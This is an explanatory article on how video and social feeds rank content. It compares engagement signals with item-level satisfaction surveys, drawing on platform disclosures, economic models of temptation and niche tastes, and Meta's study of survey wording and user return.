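# Aligning recommender rankings with what users say satisfies them

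## How feeds are ranked and what satisfaction means

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a very large stock of videos, posts or products, and puts them in order. YouTube, Facebook, X and the Chinese video app Kuaishou all use recommender systems to fill their feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a record of a day-long workshop of platform staff and academics, reports that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, watching, liking or commenting. Users produce enormous quantities of this data without prompting, but it is only indirect evidence of satisfaction. A person may watch a video to the end because they love it or because they are still waiting for it to get to the point.

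Several platforms therefore also ask some users a one-line question about a particular item and use the answers to change what the feed puts first. Satisfaction alignment means making the order of recommended items agree with users' satisfaction, as measured by surveys. Very few views produce an answer, so the platform usually trains a satisfaction model on the available answers to predict how a user would rate an item. It then applies the model to all the items that user wasn't asked about. Each prediction, called imputed satisfaction, is used in place of the missing answer when the platform adjusts the ranking.

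### From catalogue to screen

When a person opens Facebook Reels, Meta's feed of short videos, the system first gathers reels they might want, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others resemble reels they recently interacted with. A lightweight model cuts this pool to between 10 and 100 reels. Other models then make predictions about each remaining reel, and the system combines those predictions into one score and shows the reels in order of score.

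Engineers usually describe feed ranking in two stages. A candidate generator picks a manageable number of items from the whole catalogue, and a ranker orders those items for one user at one moment. The work is split because running the most powerful models on every item would take too much computation. When Facebook (2021) described its News Feed, the average user had more than 1,000 eligible posts a day and the service had more than two billion users. A lightweight model kept about 500 posts per person so that the company could use more powerful neural networks for the main scoring. These numbers vary a good deal between platforms, but on all of them an item that the candidate generator leaves out never reaches the ranker, so improving the ranker cannot bring it back.

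The ranker predicts several separate things the user might do, rather than making a single estimate of how good an item is. Meta lists ten of the significant predictions for Reels. Seven concern watching or clicking, such as how long the person will watch, whether they will finish, and whether they will go on to the next reel. The other three are the chances that the person will like the reel, hide it, or ask to see less of the same kind.

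The feed a user sees also differs somewhat from the list of posts ranked by score. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the code published by X (formerly Twitter), describes filters that remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged as unsafe, and then a step that inserts advertisements. Facebook's News Feed had a final pass for variety, which kept several videos from appearing in a row.

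### The value formula

The rule that turns the ranker's predictions into one score is the value formula. Facebook's is a weighted sum:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is a prediction about this user and this item, such as the probability of a comment, and each w is a weight that sets how much the prediction counts. The platform X has published its weights, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the 2023 values as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The new code X released in January 2026 still adds up the weighted predictions, but in August X published weights that reduced the value for a reply to 5.0.

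An example with invented numbers shows how much a ranking depends on its weights. Suppose a platform is ranking three videos and gives a weight of 1 to watching to the end, 2 to a like, 10 to a comment and −20 to a tap on "not interested".

| Video | Watch to end | Like | Comment | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Prank | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
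| Cooking lesson | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.62 |

The argument scores 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.06 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.76. It ranks first because a 6% chance of a comment adds 0.60 to its score, even though this user is less likely to like it than either of the other two and twice as likely to dismiss it as to dismiss the prank. If the comment weight is halved to 5, the prank scores 0.65, the cooking lesson 0.57 and the argument 0.46. The argument drops from first to last, although the predictions about the user haven't changed. X cut its reply weight by a larger proportion than this. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms have no agreed method for choosing the weights that best keep users coming back.

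According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August 2026 code, X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action. It does not count likes or reports. Rare actions therefore need large weights to have any effect. The weight on a like was 0.5 and the weight on a report was −234. If a viewer has a one in twenty chance of liking a post and a one in ten thousand chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234, so the two roughly balance. The claim that spread after X published its code, that one report cancels 468 likes, came from dividing one weight by the other as if they applied to counts.

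Platforms can use surveys in this formula in two ways. Facebook wrote in 2021 that it asked people which interactions were meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and took the answers into account when setting the weight of each predicted action. With this approach, every Y is still a prediction of engagement. A platform goes further when it predicts each user's survey answer for each item and adds that prediction to the formula as a separate term.

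### What users do, volunteer and answer

Watch time and clicks are implicit signals. Users watch or click because they want to see something, and the platform infers their opinion from that behavior. These signals exist for nearly everything that appears on the screen. Their weakness is that attention has many causes. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed treated outrage as interest.

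A like or a tap on "not interested" is an explicit signal, because the user means to express something by it. It is also voluntary, because the button is always there and the user decides whether and when to press it. X's ranker predicts both positive and negative actions. In the January 2026 code, the positive actions include likes, replies and follows, and the negative ones include "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

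In an item-level survey, the platform asks a user about one particular item. The answer is as explicit as a like, but the platform chooses when to ask for it, while likes come only from users who choose to give them. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a small fraction of users and items commonly accounts for most engagement, and that on most platforms a few percent of users, at most, use controls such as "see less like this". A platform that relies on likes and taps therefore learns mostly about its busiest users. It can also reach people who never press anything by showing a survey question on a random sample of views.

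Other people can see likes, too. Someone may like a cousin's holiday video out of politeness, or enjoy a video but prefer not to be seen liking it. Only the platform sees survey answers, which removes these motives, though not every reason for a misleading answer. A survey question can also be more specific than a like button. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, where the like could be for the awards, the artist or the dress.

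Questionnaire answers are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Choosing views at random also doesn't ensure that the people who reply are typical of those who were asked. Kuaishou waits until a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so a video that someone skips at once never enters the sample. The delay is sensible because users can hardly judge a video after one second, but it means the answers describe viewings that had already gone reasonably well.

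### Agreement with what?

The definition of satisfaction alignment leaves room for three different targets, and papers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

The narrowest is agreement with the answers people gave. Suppose users rate the cooking lesson above the prank and the prank above the political argument. With a comment weight of 10, the value formula reverses this order, so it orders all three pairs of videos differently from the survey. With a weight of 5, it reverses only the lesson and the prank. This kind of agreement is easy to state and is based on real replies, but a platform can check it only for the small fraction of views that have a survey response.

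Most systems aim instead to agree with a satisfaction model, because the model gives every item a number. How much this differs from the first target depends on the model. One platform at the 2024 workshop put the typical correlation between its models' predictions and users' actual answers at around 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Individual answers are noisy, and a model that predicts them poorly may still be useful for sorting items across millions of views. Even so, a ranking that agrees perfectly with such a model could reflect users' actual satisfaction only loosely.

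User welfare means how well off users are by their own considered judgement, as distinct from how much they use the product. Kuaishou's question is much narrower: Li and colleagues chose it to capture the immediate experience of the current video, in contrast to questions about lasting interests or values. Yet they say their system aims to maximise "true satisfaction", which assumes that a tap during playback reflects satisfaction in a fuller sense. In a 2017 interview about YouTube's surveys, carried by Arab News, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at the company, gave an example of how this assumption can fail. "People will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things," he said, and a viewer may sincerely report that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best of the week.

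User-level surveys, which cover a person's overall experience, attitude or well-being, come closer to measuring welfare. But because the answers aren't tied to particular videos, they can't directly show which videos to rank higher.

### From clicks to surveys

Platforms have changed which signal they use to judge whether users are satisfied before. In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would replace clicks as the leading indicator for recommendations, because a thumbnail or title can draw clicks that the video doesn't deserve. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow's 2021 account of the system, published by YouTube. YouTube told creators that more watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, and that it also meant more opportunities for revenue. YouTube thus introduced watch time as a measure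 of satisfaction, a role that surveys later partly took over.

*Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) shows that Facebook was using surveys in its News Feed work by December 2015. YouTube took a larger step in January 2017 with a satisfaction measure based on a continuing survey of nearly 10% of its users. In one version, users rated a video from the past week on a scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, had admired a recorded speech and been struck to find "nothing really in our data about how much I like this". Arab News reported that YouTube now put less emphasis on thumbs up and thumbs down, but that viewing time remained its chief goal.

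According to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019), the company's surveys on whether links were worth people's time date to May 2019, and it extended them to photos and videos that August. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, confirmed that answers to "Is this post worth your time?" helped rank the feed. By 2021, YouTube was measuring what it called valued watchtime, which counts the time spent on a video only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Few viewers rate anything, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings and tested it on real ratings held back from training. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they already used item-level surveys.

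Researchers and companies have since published more details of how these systems work. SAQRec, from 2024, uses a separate satisfaction model to fill in missing survey answers. In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Reels, which learns from users' one-to-five ratings of how well a video matches their interests. Meta calls the model's output the probability that a user is satisfied, although matching a viewer's interests may not be the same as satisfying them. The value formula now uses this output to give some videos a modest boost and demote others. Kuaishou's system, EASQ, which Li and colleagues published the same month, does not use a separately trained satisfaction model. They argue that a model trained offline cannot keep adapting to new answers, so they feed the answers into the ranker's own training as they arrive.

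## Why engagement and satisfaction come apart

Survey answers are worth collecting only if they contain information that clicks and watch time lack. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues checked this at Google with more than two million interactions that users had rated from one to five. They compared each rating with the completion ratio, the time the user spent on the item divided by its length. Higher ratings had higher median completion ratios, but completion varied widely within each rating, and viewings with the same completion ratio had very different ratings.

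Some of that spread must be noise. People use the rating scale differently, some tap carelessly, and finishing a 20-second clip means less than finishing an hour-long lecture. The comparison can't show how much of the spread is noise and how much reflects how viewers felt. Christakopoulou and colleagues, who went on to reward a recommender for predicted satisfaction, emphasize how viewers felt. Completion doesn't show whether a viewer found a video useful or misleading, or got anything lasting from it.

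Although completion and ratings rise together, a platform that ranks by watch time selects the items with the most of it, and among those items watch time may stop tracking satisfaction even if it does so across ordinary viewing. Three groups of theorists have each given a different explanation of how this can happen.

### Watching on after wanting to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl somewhere else. The host can't tell which from the eating alone, and a platform can't tell from engagement alone whether users are satisfied. The paper therefore models the user as two decision makers: an impulsive self that reacts to the item on the screen and a reflective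 self that looks ahead. Only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The model also assumes that the platform is trying to make users happy, so any harm in it comes from misreading behavior.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it stops wanting more, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. With each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content.

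A session then has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net gain of v − W per item. In the second, the user has had enough but stays until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, each at a cost of W. Together:

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

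Utility is the user's net benefit from the visit. If that benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user never opens the app.

Four invented kinds of video, with W set to 1, show how far length and value can separate.

| Kind of video | Value v | Still wants more, q | Moreishness p | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lessons | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
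| Pranks | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Padded tutorials | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Travel series | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

With the pranks, the first phase lasts two items and gives the user 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. The second phase adds 0.75/0.25 = 3 items, each of which subtracts 1, leaving a total of 1. The cooking lessons are just as good per item, but the user stops after two, so the total stays at 4. The pranks hold the user two and a half times as long as the lessons but are worth a quarter as much. Session length alone doesn't distinguish the pranks from the travel series, which is worth ten times as much to the user.

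Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that maximises utility in only two ways. It may be more moreish, like the pranks. Or, without any weakness of will on the user's part, it may hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item, like the tutorials, where a short video could have replaced a long series.

Suppose the platform treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users and keeps making the pranks more moreish. At p = 0.8, the user watches six items and gets nothing from the visit. Above that, the user stops coming. Engagement rises steadily and then suddenly disappears, with no warning in the session lengths.

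Engagement can be a good guide in this model. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising session length gives users nearly the best result available. More moreish videos may also be better, in which case some moreishness is good for the user. Survey answers are too scarce to be the only measure of each change, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out which situation a platform is in. For instance, a platform could ask people how many videos they had meant to watch. If they meant to watch two and watched five, the three extra videos equal p/(1 − p), so the moreishness p is 0.75.

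### A more tempting alternative

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) study which items people pick, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues studied how long people stay. One of the three once ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The same author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

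In their model, every item has some enrichment, meaning its inherent value to this user, and some temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. The user picks whatever has the highest choice score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ, on the assumption that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose, because rating usually involves more reflection. In the simulations, the typical λ is about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings. Ranking by ratings is less safe than it looks because the user can always choose something off the platform.

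The authors imagine a user whose alternative is online gambling. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Gambling, off the platform | 0 | 7 | 5.25 | none |

A platform that ranks by ratings offers the lecture. The lecture's choice score of 3 is lower than gambling's 5.25, so the user leaves to gamble and gains nothing. A platform that ranks by clicks offers the cat video, which scores higher than gambling and brings an enrichment of 2. The science show would have been best, since it also scores higher than gambling and brings an enrichment of 6. But if the platform showed the cat video next to it, the user would pick the cat video and gain only 2.

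In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, ranking by clicks also left users better off than ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than the items on it. The right recommendation changes when the alternative is worth more than anything on the platform. For example, a student who should be studying for an exam is best off being shown the dull lecture and going back to work.

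Anwar and colleagues therefore propose recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user would do if they turned it down. They prove that this is the best policy for a platform that knows every score and how likely each alternative is. A real platform would have to estimate these and ask users how worthwhile their time elsewhere is. They also tested the rule on the MovieLens collection of 32 million film ratings, where it beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people were choosing between, so the researchers simulated the choices from their own model. The result supports the rule if the model is right, but it isn't evidence that people behave as the model assumes. Anwar and colleagues also think the model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds where seeing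 a post and consuming it are almost the same.

### Counting choices without their worth

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model users who face no temptation and always choose what they value most. Engagement is still a misleading measure for the platform, because it records that a user chose something but not how much they valued it.

The platform in the model shows two items at a time. In the main example, popular items have an average value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have an average value of zero because they are worth a great deal to the few users with a taste for them and −1 to everyone else. If one user in a hundred has the taste, niche items are worth 99 to that user. When the taste is rare enough, showing two popular items every time provably maximises engagement, so the platform never learns which users have the taste.

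Their alternative, called PEAR, begins with one popular item and one niche item. After every choice, it updates the estimated chance that the user has the niche taste, and it switches to popular items if the estimate falls below its starting value. The trial is usually short for a user without the taste, who passes over the niche item about nine times in ten. When the taste is rare, passing it over once is practically enough to end the trial.

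For a platform that values each round at 99% of the one before, PEAR lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a platform that values only the present round, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%. Engagement and utility change by such different amounts because users offered two popular items already choose one about 84% of the time. Finding the one user in a hundred who is an enthusiast for an item can raise only that user's rate, and only to 100%. But that user values the item at 99, which adds nearly 1 to an average utility of about 1.86.

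Almost all of the gain therefore goes to a handful of people, and everyone else loses a little during the trial. The 53% figure depends on assuming that one viewer's passion can be worth a hundred times another's mild interest. Besbes and colleagues prove that PEAR comes close to the best possible engagement and utility, but only in the limit where the taste is extremely rare and the platform extremely patient. In their simulations, a simpler rule that needs no advance knowledge of how tastes vary also gave up a little engagement for a large gain in utility, provided strong niche tastes were rare enough.

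The three models treat the available content as fixed, but publishers respond to what a ranking rewards. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) supposes that honest publishers run the most clickable of their true headlines, while dishonest ones run the most clickable headline they can think of. The most-clicked headlines will then be false more often than the average headline. Readers learn to discount exciting claims, but imperfectly, because some are true. A survey helps only if readers have discovered the deception by the time they answer.

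### The case for trusting choices

Many engineers reject the idea that platforms should consider more than users' behavior. Cunningham reports that they see engagement as revealing what users prefer, and judging quality on users' behalf as paternalistic. The argument has a long history in economics. Beshears, Choi and colleagues observe in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008) that economists nearly always assume people's choices reveal their true interests.

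One explanation is that watching a video takes time the viewer could spend on something else, while answering a survey takes a second and commits them to nothing. Survey respondents can therefore describe the viewer they would like to be, for example by asking for documentaries while they continue to watch prank videos.

People's stated interests are a loose guide to what they do. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the declared interests of 698 news service users with the stories they clicked. The category a user clicked most was among their declared interests 77% of the time, but shuffling the lists between users still gave 62%. The paper also measures the overlap between the full lists of declared and clicked categories, which is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling.

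In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), researchers gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. They also asked participants to divide ten coins between kinds of content according to how much of each they wanted to see. The researchers were looking for people who engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin at most. Using coins partly addresses the objection that people can state preferences without giving anything up, because a coin given to one kind of post can't go to another. However, participants didn't have to use a feed based on their choices.

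These gaps alone can't settle whether to follow surveys or clicks, because people who distrust either one would expect them. Those who distrust surveys will see aspirations that users don't act on, and those who distrust clicks will see temptations that users would rather resist. Both studies also asked about kinds of content in general, while users answer an item-level survey about something they have just seen. People can more easily overestimate how much they will enjoy a documentary than how much they enjoyed one they just watched.

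When surveyed, users often don't disown the content that respectable people disapprove of, which suggests that their answers are not mostly aspiration. Cunningham reports that platforms asked users directly about nudity, abuse, extreme partisanship and similar material, and were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes. In a Twitter audit that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users were less keen to see more of the political tweets in their feeds, but this looks more like taste than a wish to seem virtuous.

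Retention is a better argument for ranking by engagement. Cunningham estimates that it increases daily users by between 1% and 9% in the long term, compared with feeds in roughly chronological order. Coming back day after day is hard to dismiss as a momentary impulse. But this comparison only shows that ranking by engagement is better than hardly ranking at all. Ranking by satisfaction might be better still.

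### The reply

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make choices a poorer guide to people's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by third parties, and benefits and harms that arrive at different times. A video feed meets most of them. Autoplay makes continuing to watch the passive option, most videos are new to the viewer, creators design thumbnails to attract clicks, and viewers enjoy a video before they regret watching it. Viewers do give up time to watch, but that is evidence of what they value only if they weigh the time before each video.

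Some choices are also better evidence than others of what users want. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive self often decides whether to continue. Long sessions combined with fewer visits therefore suggest moreish content, and a platform can detect this pattern without surveying users. Some evidence of inner conflict also comes from what people do rather than what they say they prefer. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of the DVD service Quickflix, which found that the films customers chose to rent and the order in which they watched them reflected different preferences.

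Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict both answers for new people. Then they recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions led to different articles.

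| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. People were less likely to choose the ideal article and enjoyed it less, but they felt better off after reading it. Someone who favors ranking by choices could object that nearly all of these outcomes are also self-reported. People who say they ideally want to read about personal finance may also feel obliged to say that it did them good. The only real choice in the table favored the actual preference. People said they were more likely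 to use the ideal service again, but the experiment didn't check whether they would.

### When an answer is the better guide

A survey has to measure different things under the three models. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, users choose correctly, so the survey only has to measure how much a choice was worth to them. A yes-or-no question can't do that, because enthusiastic and mildly pleased viewers both answer yes. A five-point scale does little better if nearly all the answers are fours and fives, as several people at the 2024 workshop complained.

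According to Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's answer about satisfaction has to come from the reflective self and take into account what else the user could have done with the time. A question at the end of a session can prompt that comparison, but a question about one video hardly does, since a viewer may truthfully call the fifth prank video funny and still wish they had stopped after the second. If the question appears during playback, the impulsive self may well answer it.

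Anwar and colleagues assume only that temptation sways ratings less than it sways choices. They defend this assumption by arguing that rating takes more thought than choosing, but they don't measure it. The results of Khambatta and colleagues suggest that the assumption holds for some questions and fails for others. When asked whether reading the article had made them better off, people favored the ideal recommendation, but when asked how enjoyable it was, they favored the same articles as the clicks did.

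## Survey questions and what their answers measure

What a platform learns from a survey depends on the question it asks. Kuaishou asks about satisfaction, while Meta has compared three other questions.

| Question | Company | Answers on offer | What the user judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Kuaishou | Satisfied, dissatisfied, uncertain | The experience at this moment |
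| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Meta | Five, from "a great deal" to "not at all" | How well the video fits their tastes |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Meta | Five, from "completely" to "not at all" | Time they have already spent |
| How likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" | Meta | Five, from "very likely" to "very unlikely" | Their own future behavior |

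Li and colleagues based Kuaishou's wording on the theory of experienced utility, which holds that asking people directly about an experience is a good way to learn how it felt. The question appears at the bottom of the screen while the video is playing, so the answer covers only the viewing so far. For the interest question, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) counts topic, sound, production style, mood and motivation as parts of a match. Users may think the question is only about the topic.

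Someone who fixed a dripping tap with the help of a two-minute video could answer these questions by saying that they are satisfied and the video was completely worth their time, but that plumbing isn't one of their interests and they are unlikely to come back for similar posts because the tap is fixed. Someone who watches celebrity gossip every night and wishes they didn't may say that the latest clip matches their interests a great deal but was barely worth their time, and that they will very likely be back tomorrow.

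### How Meta tested the return question

Meta calls its question about returning "Retentive Relevance". In *Retentive Relevance*, a study from the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues started from a psychological theory that people's intentions strongly predict what they do. They argued that questions about interest or worth don't ask about intentions.

The researchers first tested the wording in interviews of about half an hour with eight people in the United States. Participants thought aloud while they answered, and the interviewers asked what the question meant to them, which content they had in mind and how they had chosen a rating. The researchers report that seven of the eight (87.5%) consistently told the return question apart from the other two. Eight interviews are enough to catch most confusing wording, but these were all with Americans, and Meta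 then ran the survey in translation in 18 countries. It checked the translations by having them translated back.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta collected 63,708 answers to the return question, 58,872 to the interest question and 76,263 to the "worth your time" question. Each survey appeared immediately after a video, with a thumbnail as a reminder. Unlike Kuaishou, Meta also asked about videos that users had skipped.

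Bakhshi and colleagues measured how far the questions overlap by averaging each user's answers to one question within a category of content, such as fashion, and correlating those averages with the averages for another question. The return question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest, so it shares somewhat more than a third of its variation with each. Some of this overlap probably comes from the people rather than the videos, since a user who rates everything generously will have high averages on every question. Only users who answered two separate surveys could supply a pair of averages. The researchers don't report how many did, but their margins of error, about ±0.02, would fit a few thousand pairs.

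The overlap varied with the content. For motivational, educational and do-it-yourself videos, answers to the return question were closer to "worth your time" (0.69) than to interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, they were closer to interest (0.65) than to "worth your time" (0.51). People's reasons for wanting more seem to depend on the content, and their answers to the return question don't show which reason applies.

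The researchers also tried to show that the answers contain information engagement data lacks. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and found values below 0.15 between the return question and every engagement signal. These low values are weak evidence, because answers tapped at random would score zero. Rare actions also can't score high, because there is little uncertainty about them to remove. If the values are in bits, an action that follows 2% of views can't reach 0.15 with any survey question.

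Kuaishou looked for the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues found that people who tapped "satisfied" engaged with that video more than they usually did, and people who tapped "dissatisfied" engaged less. They count this as a good sign for their question. Both companies' findings can be true, since answers may correlate only weakly with behavior. But if agreement with behavior and independence from it both count as good signs, almost no question could fail this test.

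In a harder test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each respondent would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The model's inputs were the respondent's engagement over the past 28 days, their activity that day, what they had done with the video, its topic and creator, and facts about the respondent such as age group. The researchers then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

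| Answer added to the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, little history | AUC, little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likelihood of return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen user who returned than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The return question cut errors from 22 to 17 per hundred predictions. Neither of the other questions made a statistically significant difference. For users with little history on the platform, the gain in accuracy was smaller but the gain in AUC was larger. Among them, an answer of "very likely" added 8.3 percentage points to the predicted chance of return, more than any like, share or comment.

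People evidently know something about their plans for tomorrow that their history doesn't reveal. It is harder to tell how much of what they know has to do with the video. Someone who opens the app every day may answer "very likely" after a mediocre clip, and someone about to go on a camping trip may answer "unlikely" after a superb one. The 28 days of history cover the daily habit but not the camping trip. Comparing one user's answers after several videos on the same day would help to separate the effect of the video from that of the user's habits and plans. In the live test, a ranking that used predicted answers slightly increased sessions per user, which is better evidence that the videos matter.

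### Coming back and being better off

Return may be a sign of welfare, since in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But Meta asks people how likely they are to return, without asking whether they would like to. The gossip watcher can truthfully answer "very likely", and a platform that ranks by that answer will show them more gossip.

The tap video, by contrast, solved the user's problem and so removed a reason to come back. An honest answer about its worth therefore shouldn't predict whether the user returns the next day, and the failure of "worth your time" to predict return is not evidence for or against it as a measure of welfare. Bakhshi and colleagues didn't compare any of the three questions with users' own accounts of how they were doing, so their study can't show which one comes closest to measuring welfare.

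Choosing a survey question because it predicts whether users return also makes the survey less useful as a check on engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues want platforms to rely less on engagement if changes that raise it lower survey scores. A company that tried several questions and kept the best predictor of return may have discarded the ones most likely to show such a drop. Its survey scores will tend to rise whenever people come back more often, whatever the reason.

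Companies also select survey questions for things other than user return. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues recorded had experimented with wording until the answers correlated with quality measures they already used. According to the workshop record, a company could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial ranking change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Users who answer such a question partly confirm a decision the company has already made.

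Even a company that cares only about whether users return shouldn't dismiss the other questions because of Meta's prediction study. That study measured how much one answer about one video adds to a forecast for the next day, while a new ranking changes every video a person sees. Meta reports that using predicted answers to the interest question in its Reels ranking improved retention. At the 2024 workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that others had not. The result depended on the wording, the period, and whether they counted views or sessions. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong correlation at TikTok between the share of survey answers that say "like" and the number of daily users, but gives no figure for it.

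The claims for Retentive Relevance narrowed before the conference. In a version from October 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the question as a remedy for signals that fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The conference version refers instead to return to the platform, and adds that next-day predictions and a 14-day experiment can't establish longer-run value to users. Its subtitle still includes "long-term user value". Outside the industry, that phrase can mean something else, as in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025), which says the most robust evidence of such value is what people express through controls and settings.

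### Wording

Small changes in wording can considerably affect survey answers. Platform staff at the workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like the second one because people may admit to a reaction more readily when they can attribute it to others. But respondents also have to guess how strangers would react, and they can guess wrong even when they know how they feel themselves.

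A single loaded word can also affect answers. In March 2026 YouTube began asking some viewers "Does this feel like AI slop?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely", according to The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026). Notebookcheck describes another version that asks about "low-quality AI". "Slop" is an insult, so the first version encourages viewers to condemn the video. Both versions also combine two judgments, whether AI made the video and whether it is bad. A viewer who admires an obviously AI-generated animation and one who dislikes a video shot by a person might both answer "not at all".

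### Answers that bunch at the top

The fours and fives that workshop participants complained about may reflect real satisfaction rather than a flaw in the five-point scale. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) analyzes about 10,000 surveys that five Major League Baseball teams sent to fans after games. Roughly half the fans rated their experience nine or ten out of ten, which the study interprets to mean that most people who go to a game and complete the survey had a good time. Users of a video feed may also be mostly satisfied, since the ranker has already removed most of what it predicted they would dislike.

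Honest answers can still be useless for ranking if nearly all of them are the same. According to the workshop record, "worth your time" is a low bar that doesn't separate videos that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it.

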